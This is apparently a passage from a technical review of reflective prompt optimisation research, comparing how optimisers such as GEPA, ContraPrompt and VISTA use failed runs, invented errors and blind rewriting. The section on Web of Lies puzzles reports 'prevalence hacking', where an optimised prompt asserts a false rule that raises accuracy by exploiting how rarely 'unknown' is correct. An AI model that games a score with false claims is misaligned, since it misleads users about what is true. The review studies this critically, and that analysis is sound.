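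On LiveBench-Math, the final prompt did more damage when the reflector saw successes as well as failures, although in theory the successes should stop it from damaging what already works. With failures only, the final prompt turned 7.5 per cent of the right answers wrong and corrected 63.8 per cent of the wrong ones. With a balanced mix, it turned 25.0 per cent of the right answers wrong and corrected 51.7 per cent of the wrong ones.

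Letting the language model choose between prompts worked poorly, perhaps because a model can write a good prompt without being able to recognise one by reading it. The model read the five candidates and the examples but not the candidates' scores, and the program ran only the chosen prompt on the three questions. On three of the five datasets, no new prompt did well enough to replace the original. On average, this strategy took 16.0 rounds to find a prompt that beat the one it was revising, compared with 4.1 when the choice was based on scores.

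### Rewriting a prompt without reading any runs

Two of the nine strategies are controls in which the reflector receives the current prompt and a short description of the task, but no questions, replies or scores. In the weaker version, the program sends the first new prompt straight to the validation set. In the stronger version, it tests all five new prompts on three questions each, as it does when the reflector receives some runs.

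The stronger blind version reached an average accuracy of 50.4 per cent, and the reflector that read a natural mix of runs reached 49.6 per cent with the same method of choosing between prompts. Reading the runs therefore made no measurable difference on average. The reflector could write useful instructions from its prior knowledge of such tasks, and selection by score kept the ones that worked.

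The task description gave the blind reflector some of what it might have learned from failures. For LiveBench-Math, this included the fact that some answers are a single letter and others a three-digit number. A blind reflector should do worse on a task with unusual rules that nobody has written down. This may be why reading runs did better on HotpotQA, where the natural mix gained 2.7 points and the blind search never found a prompt to replace the original.

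Without this control, a successful optimisation log doesn't show that the diagnosis caused the improvement. Suppose the plumbing firm's reflector reads three misclassified messages, writes a paragraph about the missing definition of "urgent" and produces a prompt that gets four more messages right. A blind reflector might have added the same definition, since it is an obvious addition to such a prompt. To show that the messages mattered, the firm would have to compare its result with that of blind rewriting that went through the same tests.

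Failures-only does beat blind rewriting on average, by 53.9 per cent to 50.4. But the lead comes from the two maths datasets, especially LiveBench-Math, where it is 21 points. Blind rewriting did better on the other three datasets.

The two blind versions differ by 3.1 points. The stronger one scored higher on all five datasets, but on HotpotQA both kept the starting prompt, so the difference of 0.9 there is noise. The three-question test picks the best of five prompts and also stops unsuccessful ones from reaching the validation set. Either could account for the gain.

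The study's most serious limitation is that Zhou and Cheng ran each strategy only once on each dataset, for 45 searches in all. They tested each final prompt three times, which reduces the noise in its measured score but not the effect of chance on which prompt the search finds. A different random choice of questions in the second round could lead the search to a different final prompt.

In the nine of 45 searches that ended with the starting prompt, retesting it changed its measured accuracy by up to 1.3 points. The variation between searches is probably much larger. If repeated searches had a standard deviation of 5 points on each dataset, the difference between two strategies' five-dataset averages would have a standard error of about 3.2 points. The gap between blind rewriting and the natural mix is 0.8 points, so the study can't show which is better, or rule out a benefit of a few points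 from reading runs.

Validation scores predicted test scores poorly on some tasks. The nine strategies gained 10.7 points on average on IFBench's validation examples but only 2.9 on its test examples. On GPQA they gained 4.9 points in validation, but every new prompt scored lower than the original on the test.

A small model played both roles, with its extended reasoning turned off. A stronger reflector might learn more from the same failures, so these results are weak evidence about optimisers that use a leading model to read the runs.

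### Setting a failure beside a success

Failures may teach a reflector so little partly because a failed run has many features, any of which could be to blame. Suppose a target model gives a long, wrong answer to a question about two films after looking up only one of them. The cause could be the length or the missing search. If another run looked up both films and gave an equally long but correct answer, the missing search becomes the more likely cause. Contrastive evidence puts such runs side by side.

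Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi (2026), in *ContraPrompt*, compare two attempts at the same question. Their optimiser repeats these steps:

1. The target model tries each training question up to three times. After a failure, it gets some feedback, which may only be that the answer was wrong and that it should think more carefully.
2. The program pairs the best attempt at a question with the worst, provided that their scores differ.
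3. A second language model reads both traces and writes a rule describing what the better attempt did. The rule has to name a kind of input, a strategy and a reason why the strategy works.
4. If every attempt at a question failed, the program groups it with similar failures and the language model looks for a common pattern.
5. The language model sorts the rules into those that always apply and those for particular kinds of question. The target model then receives only the rules that fit its question.
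6. The program scores the new rules on the training questions and saves them if they beat the best result so far. It stops after three rounds without improvement, or after 15 in total.

Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules. Each benchmark uses a different measure, so the scores below are comparable only within a row.

| Benchmark | Test examples | Baseline | GEPA | ContraPrompt |
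|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 200 | 25.02 | 39.77 | 48.06 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 540 | 26.11 | 87.59 | 88.33 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 98 | 63.27 | 67.35 | 74.49 |
| GDPR-Bench (privacy violations in app code) | 687 | 10.12 | 12.15 | 14.36 |

ContraPrompt beats GEPA by a substantial margin on HotpotQA, but by only seven questions on GPQA Diamond and four on BIG-Bench Hard. The two optimisers use different evidence, and ContraPrompt also gives the target model different rules for different questions. When it used one flat list of rules instead, its scores fell by 6 per cent on average.

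In the ablations, removing the retries and the pairs lowered the scores by an average of 16 per cent of their value. Keeping the pairs but showing the rule-writer only the final answers lowered them just as much. If that result holds up, the useful information was in the reasoning traces rather than the answers.

However, some of the most useful rules needed no reasoning traces. One rule for HotpotQA is that the model should give only the exact answer, because the scorer penalises every extra word. Anyone could learn this by comparing a wordy answer with the correct one. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules correct the format rather than the reasoning.

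Both attempts in a pair use the same question, model and prompt, but the successful one usually came after feedback that the first didn't have, so the pair also isn't a controlled experiment. A model's reasoning may change in several ways after a warning to think carefully, and the rule-writer has to guess which change led to the success. Rishav and colleagues point out this problem and suggest retrying without feedback.

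Even if the model retried without feedback, some of its correct answers would be lucky guesses. GPQA Diamond questions have four options, so a model that picked again at random would be right 25 per cent of the time. About 24 per cent of the observed retries succeeded. Some of those successes may have involved no better reasoning, yet the rule-writer must produce a rule and a reason for each pair of failed and successful attempts. Several successful and failed attempts per question would help to separate real differences from chance.

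### Groups of similar examples

*Contrastive Reflection for Iterative Prompt Optimization*, by a team at LinkedIn, compares different questions of a similar kind. The program records features of each run, such as the answer's length and whether the retrieved text contained the correct answer. It then builds a decision tree, which repeatedly splits the runs into two groups to separate right answers from wrong ones as far as possible.

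The program measures how mixed a group is by its entropy. If a share $p$ of the answers in group $S$ are wrong, then

$$H(S) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

Entropy is 1 when half the answers are wrong and 0 when all are right or all are wrong. The best split reduces the average entropy most. Suppose 50 of 100 answers are wrong. If 36 of the 40 long answers are wrong but only 14 of the 60 short ones, splitting by length lowers the average entropy from 1 to about 0.66. The program would choose that split over one by topic that left each group with half its answers wrong.

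The program picks a group with many failures and shows the reflector some of them, a few successes from the same group, and the rule that defines the group. The reflector proposes an edit that should fix the failures without harming the successes. The edit must then raise the validation score.

The LinkedIn team tested one such edit on 500 held-out HotpotQA questions, with GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model. They also tried leaving out the successes, and choosing failures and successes at random instead of from one group.

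| What the reflector saw | Test accuracy | Answers repaired | Answers broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (starting prompt) | 51.4 | – | – |
| Failures from one group | 54.6 | 35 | 19 |
| Random failures and successes | 59.0 | 52 | 14 |
| Failures and successes from one group | 60.4 | 54 | 9 |

Adding successes from the same group added 5.8 points. Using the tree instead of random examples added 1.4 points, well within the margin of error. The edit based on the tree broke five fewer answers than the one based on random examples, but that is also a small difference when comparing only one edit of each kind.

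Most of the failures in the chosen group were answers that were too long, such as a full sentence where the expected answer was a name. The successes beside them were short. The resulting edit was an instruction to return only the exact short answer from the text. This diagnosis is simple and the edit does little else, so the 54 repairs are fairly good evidence for the diagnosis. But contrastive evidence wasn't necessary to find this problem, since MIPROv2 reached 59.4 per cent on the same questions without analysing failures.

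The method's second edit shows that contrast can also mislead the reflector. The reflector's diagnosis was that some short answers left out necessary qualifiers. The resulting edit corrected seven validation answers but made 36 correct ones wrong, so the program rejected it.

Zhou and Cheng, by contrast, found that adding successes made little difference on average and hurt on LiveBench-Math. They did not choose successes that resembled the failures, but this can't explain the disagreement, because random successes also worked well for the LinkedIn team. The tasks and models differed, and each result rests on very few edits or searches. Whether successes help may depend on the fault. A short correct answer makes an overlong one easy to spot, but a correct proof may be little help in finding an error in a different proof.

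A third kind of contrast is between runs of the same task before and after an edit. EMHO-Merge, a version of EMHO for several tasks at once, shows the optimiser traces of the episodes that began to succeed or fail after the last edit. One edit had the robot step sideways before moving forward again if it was blocked or kept making the same approach. This helped on basic navigation, but on a longer task it repeatedly sent the robot into nearby obstacles. The optimiser can compare such cases to look for a condition that separates them. Here, it restricted the sidestep to cases where something was actually in the way. Average success during the search was higher than when the optimiser pooled the tasks.

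### Choosing which examples to show

GEPA goes through its training examples in random order, three at a time, regardless of what the current prompt gets wrong. *AdaGEPA* (Chen, Wang and Chen, 2026) first tried replacing all three with examples that had large errors, failed repeatedly or covered neglected topics. This improved the early prompts but did not consistently improve the best prompt at the end of the search. An edit that fixes three hard cases can leave other errors uncorrected or damage answers that were already right.

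Their method, AdaGEPA, replaces at most one of the three examples. In one task, the model must track what a user wants over the course of a conversation, including the general intention and details such as a date or a city. If stored scores show that the current prompt handles intentions well but often gets details wrong, AdaGEPA can swap in an example that tests the details. The other two examples remain a random sample of the task. The swap needs no extra calls to a language model.

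The aim is to raise the best validation score in the pool, not just to improve the prompt under revision. If $H_t$ is the best score before round $t$ and $H_{t+1}^{(a)}$ is the best score after showing the reflector the examples $a$, then the value of that choice is

$$U(a) = \mathbb{E}\left[H_{t+1}^{(a)} - H_t\right].$$

Suppose the best prompt in the pool scores 80 and the reflector improves another prompt from 70 to 76. The best score is still 80, so the edit adds nothing to $U$ in that round, though it may lead to a better prompt later. Zhou and Cheng's failures-only reflector improved the prompt it was revising about once every 3.2 rounds, but improved on the best prompt so far only once every 10.3 rounds.

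Chen and colleagues compared AdaGEPA with GEPA's random choice on six benchmarks, using GPT-4.1 Mini as the target model and GPT-5.1 as the reflector. AdaGEPA had higher average validation scores at equal numbers of runs. In their first study of the conversation task, AdaGEPA's prompts after 560 runs (half the budget) did better on new conversations than GEPA's did after the full budget.

AdaGEPA needs separate rules for each task, and the researchers fixed these rules before the comparison. The rules use knowledge of the task's structure, such as the difference between an intention and a detail, which random selection does not use. Some of the gain may therefore come from what people already knew about where such tasks go wrong.

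## Whether diagnoses name the real cause of failure

If a reflector bases its diagnosis on the failures it reads, false failures should change the diagnosis. Suppose the plumbing firm's reflector reads three misclassified messages and concludes that the prompt needs a definition of "urgent". The firm could show it three messages that the target model classified correctly, with the labels switched so that they look like errors. If the reflector reaches the same conclusion, it probably didn't draw it from the messages.

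The same test works on scores. If edits based on false failures raise the score less than edits based on real ones, the reflector was using the failures. If there is no difference, the result is harder to interpret, because the reflector may not be using the failures or the acceptance test may be rejecting the bad edits.

False failures can also contain a lot of true information. If an experimenter changes only the reference answers, the reflector still reads the real questions and the target model's real replies, and it can detect that a reply ran too long or stopped halfway. The verdicts are often true as well. Suppose the target model gets 40 of 100 questions right, and the experimenter replaces every reference answer with a wrong one. The 40 right replies are now marked wrong, but most of the 60 wrong replies are still correctly marked wrong.

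### Invented errors

Ma and colleagues ran this test on 2023 models, with GPT-4 as the reflector and Llama-2-70B-chat as the target. They used ProTeGi and a variant that summarises the reasons for the errors. In one condition, GPT-4 read real errors. In the other, the researchers flipped the target model's answers to the training examples and gave GPT-4 a sample of the resulting "errors". The rest of the search was the same.

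On three of the four tasks, accuracy rose about as much with invented errors as with real ones. On the fourth, counting the objects in a list, results were slightly worse with invented errors, although the best prompts still had similar scores.

Ma and colleagues then had GPT-4 sort the diagnoses for the counting task by the problem they described. They compared the diagnoses of Llama's invented errors, Llama's real errors and the real errors of another target model, GPT-3.5-Turbo. The same problems dominated all three sets. One problem, that the model might not count "a" or "an" as one object, accounted for 12 per cent of the diagnoses for Llama's invented errors, 20 per cent for Llama's real errors and 22.7 per cent for GPT-3.5-Turbo's real errors. GPT-4 sometimes reported this problem in prompts that already told the model to count "a" and "an" as one.

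Two target models can share a weakness, so similar diagnoses of their real errors are weak evidence that GPT-4 was guessing. The overlap with diagnoses of invented errors is stronger evidence. But the complaint about "a" and "an" was more common with real errors, so those errors may have influenced the diagnoses somewhat. The sorting also covered only one task, the one where invented errors seemed to do a little harm.

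From the second round on, more than half of GPT-4's diagnoses of a prompt repeated a complaint from that prompt's history. The complaints may have been guesses, or they may have been correct but the edits hadn't fixed the problem, which was common with target models that often ignored new instructions.

The same study found that some reflections were useful. Ma and colleagues searched for better wordings of both the starting prompts and ProTeGi's early edited prompts. On most tasks, the best rewording of an edited prompt beat the best rewording of a starting prompt. Rewording keeps the meaning, so the advantage must have come from content that GPT-4 added. The comparison doesn't show whether GPT-4 took that content from the errors or already knew it.

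Ma and colleagues' remedy was to ask the reflector, GPT-4, a narrower question. GPT-4 writes the prompt as a list of steps, with a worked example of how to follow them. After a failure, they ask it to name the step that went wrong and break that step into smaller ones. On the counting task, Llama's accuracy rose from 48.5 to 88.5 per cent in two rounds. In one case, Llama kept adding up lists of numbers incorrectly, and the new prompt had it add one number at a time.

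A claim that a particular step failed is easier to check against the trace than a general complaint about the prompt. But the steps were not enough without the worked example. Accuracy fell to 38.5 per cent when the researchers replaced the example with an order to follow the instructions strictly.

### Wrong answers and missing answers

False "correct" answers caused no significant drop in accuracy in Melcer and colleagues' experiment, which used a newer model and many more runs. They used Claude 3.7 Sonnet for every role and tested on three datasets, GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science), Multistep Arithmetic (calculations with made-up operators) and Web of Lies (puzzles about who is telling the truth). Each run went through 30 training questions and produced a new prompt after every three.

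The reflector saw correct answers, wrong answers or no answers. On GPQA, the wrong answer was always the option after the correct one. On the arithmetic problems, it was the correct number plus a random whole number between −10 and 10, and on the puzzles it was a random answer. Each question kept the same wrong answer throughout. The researchers also tried writing edits both with TextGrad's chain of requests and with a single request.

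The table shows p-values for a drop in test accuracy compared with runs that used correct answers. Each entry is the lower of the p-values for the two ways of writing edits. The significance threshold was 0.0125.

| Dataset | Wrong answers, no acceptance test | Wrong answers, acceptance test | Missing answers, no acceptance test | Missing answers, acceptance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.87 | 0.65 |
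| Multistep Arithmetic | 0.23 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.38 |
| Web of Lies | 0.26 | 0.45 | below 0.001 | 0.46 |

None of the 12 tests of wrong answers came close to the threshold. In five of them the p-value was above 0.5, which roughly means that the runs with wrong answers did at least as well as the others.

The results without an acceptance test are more informative, because runs with one used so many tokens that there were only five per condition. With five runs, a single comparison had a 12 per cent chance of detecting a large effect (0.8 standard deviations), compared with 79 per cent for 30 runs. Ten results can be split into two groups of five in 252 ways, and only the three most extreme splits would have passed the significance threshold. The five-run comparisons therefore provide very little evidence about optimisers such as GEPA and TextGrad, which check their edits.

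With both ways of writing edits, missing answers did hurt on Web of Lies when there was no acceptance test, and they hurt more than wrong answers. A reflector given a wrong answer is still told that the reply failed, which is often true, and can see what an answer looks like. Without an answer, it has to judge whether "unknown" was a reasonable reply to a puzzle, which is a large part of what makes these puzzles hard.

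Melcer and colleagues also ran the optimiser for 100 rounds instead of ten, which took it through every training question ten times. If its edits recorded what went wrong on particular questions, accuracy on those questions should have kept rising, but it was about the same after the tenth pass as after the first. Training on the wrong answers for 100 rounds didn't yield prompts that produced them either. On GPQA, every wrong answer was the option after the correct one, so one simple rule would have covered them all. Each test had only five runs, but a prompt that reproduced the wrong answers would have been easy to spot.

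The reflector did get useful information from the runs. With correct answers and no acceptance test, reflection beat rewriting without any examples on Web of Lies and on the arithmetic problems, with p-values of about 0.00001. This advantage is compatible with wrong answers doing no harm if the useful information was in the target model's replies. A reflector doesn't need the correct answer to detect that the target model is giving up early or reaching its limit of 5,000 tokens.

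Correct answers may matter more for choosing edits than for writing them. In an exploratory experiment, Melcer and colleagues always showed the reflector wrong answers and varied whether the acceptance test used correct or wrong ones. Using wrong answers in the acceptance test significantly lowered accuracy in one of six comparisons, the arithmetic problems with TextGrad's chain of requests (p = 0.0238, threshold 0.025). One marginal result in six is weak evidence, though the drop is in the expected direction.

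### A false diagnosis that raised accuracy

The clearest example of a useful but false diagnosis comes from the Web of Lies puzzles. In a simplified version, Alice calls Bob a liar, Bob says that Charlie tells the truth, and Charlie is lying. The solver must work out whether Alice is telling the truth. The real puzzles are longer and ask about three characters. Sometimes the statements don't settle whether a character is truthful, and the right answer is "unknown". Such cases are uncommon, and Claude is usually wrong when it answers "unknown".

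Melcer and colleagues tried to find out why one prompt did particularly well. They tested versions with one of its eight main sections missing and versions with only one section, running each version five times. The third section accounted for the prompt's strong performance. It contained an instruction to be extremely persistent and a statement that the puzzles "are ALWAYS designed to have definitive answers".

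The prompt came from a version of the optimiser in which a language model, the critic, comments on the target model's replies. The critic doesn't see the correct answers, although the optimiser uses them to improve the critic's own prompt. In the batch that led to the third section, the target model had answered "unknown" to everything. For one puzzle, the critic said the right answer was that Raymond, Murphy and Sima all tell the truth. This was false, because it really was impossible to determine whether one of them tells the truth.

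The reflector accepted the critic's claim and concluded that the target model had given up too easily on puzzles that always have definite answers. The model did say "unknown" too often, but some of the puzzles have no definite answer. The edit put the false claim into the prompt in capital letters, and the acceptance test could not have caught the error because the edit raised accuracy.

A false rule can improve results, as a made-up example shows. Suppose the target model answers "unknown" on 40 of 120 puzzles and is right on eight of them. A prompt that effectively bans "unknown" loses those eight. If the model then keeps working on the other 32 and solves 20, it gains 12 puzzles overall, or ten percentage points. Melcer and colleagues call this prevalence hacking, because the prompt exploits how rarely "unknown" is the right answer. The same prompt would probably do badly on a set of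 puzzles where "unknown" was right half the time.

When the reflector saw the correct answers, it had to allow for the cases where "unknown" was right, so it typically wrote milder advice, such as trying several approaches before concluding "unknown". The advice was accurate, but Claude often followed it only partly and still gave up early. This suggests that the false claim worked because it was more forceful. However, the two kinds of advice came from different runs, and the ablation tested the third section as a whole. No experiment replaced only the false sentence with a true one.

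### Gains from format

A correct diagnosis can also be less interesting than the gain in score suggests. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (October 2026) tested GEPA on MATH-500, a set of competition maths problems, with Claude Opus 4.8 as the reflector. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model, solved 85.2 per cent of 250 held-out problems with a one-line starting prompt and 90.8 per cent with GEPA's prompt (p = 0.0047).

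GEPA's prompt tells the model to output only the final answer, in the box the scorer checks, and to give exact values instead of decimals. It also specifies how to write multiple-choice answers and includes a few mathematical reminders, such as an identity relating determinants to areas. A reader might conclude that the model had been getting the maths wrong.

The experimenters checked every problem whose result changed. The new prompt repaired 18 answers and broke four, for a net gain of 14, or 5.6 points. In 12 of the 18 repaired cases, the model had originally used up its 4,096 tokens without producing a visible answer. In the other six, its original answer was mathematically equivalent to the right one but in a form the scorer didn't accept, such as 106 instead of 106°. The experimenters found no case in which the new prompt corrected a demonstrable error in the maths.

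This was a real improvement, because a user gets no answer from a model that runs out of tokens. The prompt also shortened the average output from 1,104 to 727 tokens. But the improvement is not evidence that the model lacked the mathematical facts in the reminders. The audit is also incomplete, because nobody could read the model's reasoning in the 12 cases without an answer. Some of those attempts may have been going wrong before the tokens ran out.

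The gain was larger with another target model, Qwen3.8-27B, whose accuracy rose from 82.8 to 90.4 per cent. The new prompt corrected 22 wrong answers and introduced three errors. It has similar rules about format and also tells the model to avoid exhaustive searches and check its work. Accuracy on intermediate algebra rose from 63.5 to 92.3 per cent, which could reflect better reasoning. The experimenters did not audit these answers in the same way and say only that the results improved.

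Other diagnoses in the study were too specific. SkillOpt, the other optimiser in the comparison, edits a document of advice that goes into the prompt. Its advice for MATH-500 with DeepSeek included a fact about distances in a regular octahedron and a special case of the 8-15-17 right triangle, both apparently from training problems. The lack of these facts may well have caused the original failures, but such facts seldom help with new problems. A six-point gain on the examples used for selection shrank to 0.4 points on the held-out examples.

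On HotpotQA, SkillOpt's document included an instruction for DeepSeek to add qualifiers to its answers, as in "8,211 at the 2010 census" instead of "8,211". The document raised the selection score by 0.8 points, enough to pass the acceptance test, but lowered the held-out F1 by 6.2. It also contained other advice, so the qualifiers may not account for the whole loss. LinkedIn's contrastive optimiser made nearly the same mistake on the same dataset. In both cases the diagnosis fitted a few failures but was wrong about most of the task.

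### The case that GEPA finds real strategies

In *P2O*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) argue that GEPA finds valid strategies, not shortcuts. They train a Qwen model on maths problems by reinforcement learning. When the model solves a problem at most once in six attempts, GEPA looks for a prompt that helps with such problems. They then train the model on the attempts it made with that prompt, but leave the prompt out, so that the model can eventually solve such problems without it.

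By a shortcut, they mean a prompt that contains the answers to training problems. They give four reasons for ruling this out:

- In one case, the model had 1,680 hard problems for writing prompts, and GEPA's reflector typically saw fewer than 300 of them.
- A new prompt had to do well on 300 other hard problems to survive.
- Between 15 and 25 prompts served thousands of problems, and the program did not match prompts to problems by their content.
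- The trained model did better on new problems with no prompt at all. A 4-billion-parameter model scored 55.3 per cent on the 2024 AIME, compared with 33.8 after ordinary GRPO training.

These are good reasons to think that the prompts don't just contain answers. But the MATH-500 prompt didn't contain leaked answers either, and its gain still came from format and from finishing in time. Format probably doesn't explain the trained model's advantage in *P2O*, because the GRPO model was also rewarded only for correct answers in the required box, so it had the same chance to learn the format.

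Lu and colleagues also describe a prompt that supplied real mathematical content. The problem asks for the radius of the smallest sphere that can hold four spheres of radius 1. Without help, the model put three spheres on a plane with the fourth on top and arrived at $1+\sqrt{2} \approx 2.41$. GEPA's prompt suggested placing objects at the corners of regular solids, and gave the ratio of a tetrahedron's centre-to-corner distance to its edge, $\sqrt{3/8}$. The edge here is 2, so the answer is

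$$1 + 2\sqrt{3/8} = 1 + \frac{\sqrt{6}}{2} \approx 2.22,$$

which is correct. The model cited the hint in its solution, so the hint probably did change the result.

This is one hand-picked example, and the reflector may have got the tetrahedron from its own knowledge of geometry instead of from the failed attempts. Lu and colleagues didn't try false failures, which might have distinguished the two. They also replaced GEPA with a single round of reflection on each hard problem. Average accuracy on six benchmarks was 50.4 per cent, compared with 54.8 for ordinary GRPO and 63.0 for the full method, so reflection helped only when combined with GEPA's repeated search and selection by score.

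### When bad feedback does harm

Irrelevant feedback does harm when it is meant to correct a particular answer. Banerjee, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs are Superior Feedback Providers*, asked language models to spot lies in messages between players of Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. GPT-3 guessed which messages were lies, and GPT-4 commented on the guesses without knowing the truth, then used its comments to revise them. The F1 score for detecting lies was 39 per cent higher than when GPT-4 answered directly.

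Performance fell significantly when Banerjee and colleagues shuffled the comments among the conversations. It also fell when they replaced every comment with the words "No feedback", so most of the benefit came from what the comments said. In one conversation, for example, GPT-4 pointed out that a player's claim about Germany's plans didn't match the orders Germany had submitted, a comment that would be no use for judging any other conversation.

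This experiment did not change any prompts, which is probably why its result differs from those of Ma and Melcer and their colleagues. A prompt has to work for questions that the reflector has never seen, so the details of any one failure matter much less to it than to a comment that has to fit one answer. If an optimiser shuffled its comments among failures on the same task, advice such as "answer in one word" would still apply.

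Lin, Lubis and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Reinforcing for Long-term Planning of Large Language Models*, tested noisy feedback in an optimiser that edits prompts. The target system helps simulated users find hotels, restaurants and trains over several turns. After each batch of ten conversations, a language model called the reflector comments on every turn, predicts the user's mood and whether the conversation will succeed, and suggests improvements. Another language model then rewrites the prompt.

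The researchers flipped some of the external verdicts on whether a conversation had succeeded. Performance held up when they flipped 20 or 40 per cent of the verdicts, but declined at 60 per cent. If a share $f$ of the verdicts are flipped at random, the share of true verdicts minus the share of false ones is

$$(1-f) - f = 1 - 2f,$$

which is 0.6, 0.2 and −0.2 at the three noise levels. At 40 per cent, the verdicts are only slightly more often right than wrong. At 60 per cent they are misleading on balance.

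The decline at 60 per cent noise suggests that the verdicts have some influence, but the small effect at 40 per cent suggests that the optimiser gets most of its information elsewhere. Lin and colleagues point to the comments on individual turns, which don't depend on the verdicts. Other sources of information could also explain why wrong reference answers did so little harm in Melcer and colleagues' experiment, where the target model's replies remained intact and many of the verdicts were still true.

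The optimiser worked substantially better when the reflector also saw the user's goal and the system's calls to its database, even though the reflector could often have inferred both from the conversation. The reflector therefore wasn't relying only on general knowledge of such tasks. Each version was trained four times and tested on 100 conversations, so the results are reasonable evidence of large differences but not of small ones.

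### Finding a known fault in a log

All these experiments judge diagnoses indirectly, by their effect on scores. A more direct test is to give a language model the records of a failure whose cause is known and check whether it finds that cause. Software engineers can create such failures by deliberately breaking part of a system.

Lu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Fault Localization*, did this with 500 faults in a system of many small services that call one another. A fault can spread between services, so the one that triggers the alarm may be several steps away from the one that failed. The researchers worked out the true path of each fault, then had language-model agents search the system's logs and measurements to name the faulty service and describe how the fault had spread.

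The table shows five of the ten combinations of agent and model. The last two columns give F1 scores for finding the affected services and the links along which the fault spread, using only the cases in which the agent named the right service.

| Agent | Model | Right service named (%) | Affected services (F1) | Links between them (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| mABC | Qwen3.5 Plus | 42.6 | 0.49 | 0.15 |
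| OpenRCA | Qwen3.5 Plus | 46.6 | 0.57 | 0.36 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Qwen3.5 Plus | 79.2 | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Claude Code | Qwen3.5 Plus | 79.6 | 0.81 | 0.65 |
| ThinkDepth.ai | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 90.0 | 0.82 | 0.67 |

The best combination of agent and model found the faulty service nine times out of ten, so language models can often identify a real cause from records. They are worse at explaining how that cause produced the failure. Even when an agent named the right service, its account of the causal links never scored above 0.67 on average. Switching ThinkDepth.ai from Qwen to Claude raised the share of correctly identified services by 10.8 percentage points, but barely improved the account of the links when the service was right.

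Long chains of causes were harder for most agents. With Qwen, ThinkDepth.ai found 85.5 per cent of the faults two steps from the alarm and 57.1 per cent of those five steps away. With Claude, the figures were 88.2 and 85.7 per cent.

A prompt optimiser's reflector usually gets a fixed set of traces and writes its diagnosis in one go, whereas the more successful of these agents ran dozens of searches and could follow up whatever they found. The reflector's task is also different, because logs may show a broken service failing, but a missing instruction leaves no such record. Even a reflector that finds the exact step where a run went wrong still has to guess which change to the prompt would have prevented the error.

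Lu and colleagues read the 154 investigations in which ThinkDepth.ai named the wrong service and sorted the mistakes. In 54 per cent of Claude's failures and 68 per cent of Qwen's, the agent claimed that a fault had spread from one service to another without checking the connection between them. In 42 per cent of Claude's failures and 33 per cent of Qwen's, it blamed the service with the most obvious symptoms, although the fault had started elsewhere. They then built a prototype that makes agents base their claims on the evidence and verify them before answering. On two other sets of faults, it raised the share of correct diagnoses by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points.

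## Testing a diagnosis before accepting the edit

A diagnosis is easiest to judge when people already know why the prompt fails. In *Reflection in the Dark*, Liu, Xia and colleagues (2026) studied one such prompt, GEPA's official starting prompt for the GSM8K maths problems. It asks for a step-by-step solution, but its output format puts the final answer first.

A language model writes from left to right, so each word can depend only on the words before it. With this format, the model has to give its answer before doing any working. In the paper's example, Tom has two bags of three apples. The model answers 8 and then writes that 2 × 3 = 8.

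The target model was Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, with its thinking mode turned off. It got 23.81 per cent of the 1,319 test questions right. When the researchers swapped the two fields and changed nothing else, it got 85.59 per cent right, so the original field order caused most of the failures.

None of GEPA's edits changed the order of the fields. In the published log of ten rounds, the reflector added instructions to double the distance for a round trip, apply discounts one after another and check sums. These are understandable responses to solutions full of arithmetic errors. Test accuracy after optimisation was 13.50 per cent.

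The drop from 23.81 to 13.50 is less certain than the failure to find the defect. The researchers used a single random seed, and GEPA finished at 23.43 when GPT-4o mini was the reflector. The best prompt in the published log also got 19 of 50 validation questions right, whereas a prompt with a true accuracy of 13.5 per cent should get about seven. The difference is about five standard deviations, too large for the winner's curse to explain. The log and the test score may come from different runs.

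### How VISTA found the defect

Unlike GEPA, Liu and colleagues' optimiser, VISTA, separates the diagnosis from the rewriting and records the supposed cause. A normal round goes as follows:

1. The program picks a prompt from a pool, as GEPA does, and runs it on eight training questions.
2. A language model reads the failures and proposes three different causes. Each has a label from a list of failure types, a description and a suggested fix. About one hypothesis in ten is free of the list.
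3. The language model writes one new prompt for each hypothesis, with instructions to leave unrelated parts alone.
4. The program runs the three new prompts on the same eight questions. It picks the one with the largest gain, if any of them did better than the old prompt.
5. It tests the winner on 50 validation questions and adds it to the pool unless another prompt dominates it.
6. It records the label and the gain in a tree that links each prompt to the one it came from. The language model sees this history in later rounds.

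In about one in five rounds, the program instead discards the prompt and builds a new one from the target model's natural output. This lets the search escape a bad starting prompt.

The table shows test accuracy from three starting prompts. The target model for AIME-2025 was GPT-4.1 Mini.

| Task | Starting prompt | Unoptimised | GEPA | VISTA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Answer before solution | 23.81 | 13.50 | 87.57 |
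| GSM8K | Solution before answer | 85.59 | 86.53 | 87.34 |
| GSM8K | Minimal | 20.67 | 21.68 | 85.67 |
| AIME-2025 | Answer before solution | 38.67 | 44.00 | 46.00 |
| AIME-2025 | Solution before answer | 40.00 | 39.33 | 46.67 |
| AIME-2025 | Minimal | 40.00 | 42.00 | 44.00 |

VISTA found the defect in its first round. The rewrite for the field-order hypothesis answered six more of the eight questions correctly, while the other two rewrites brought no improvement. In the third round, VISTA went back to the original prompt and swapped only the two fields. Validation accuracy rose from 30 to 86 per cent. VISTA's final test score was two points higher than the score from the swap alone.

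The gains on AIME-2025 were small. The model answered each of the 30 problems five times, so a two-point lead over GEPA is three answers out of 150. Swapping the fields also made little difference there. A diagnosis that explains most of one model's failures may explain very few of another's on a different task.

### The list contained the diagnosis

People wrote VISTA's list of seven failure types by hand. The first is a format that requires "the final answer before the reasoning steps", so the language model had the correct diagnosis available from the start.

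Liu and colleagues tested how much the list mattered by having VISTA generate every hypothesis without it. VISTA still proposed three causes, wrote three prompts and tested them separately, but accuracy was 22.97 per cent, slightly below that of the unoptimised prompt. With the list and only one hypothesis per round, accuracy was 75.97 per cent. The list accounted for most of the improvement, and testing several hypotheses at once added about ten points.

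A checklist of common defects is still a sensible tool. Engineers can write it once and use it for many prompts, and choosing the right defect from a list of seven is much easier than thinking of it unaided. But a fair test of VISTA's ability to diagnose would use a defect that isn't on the list.

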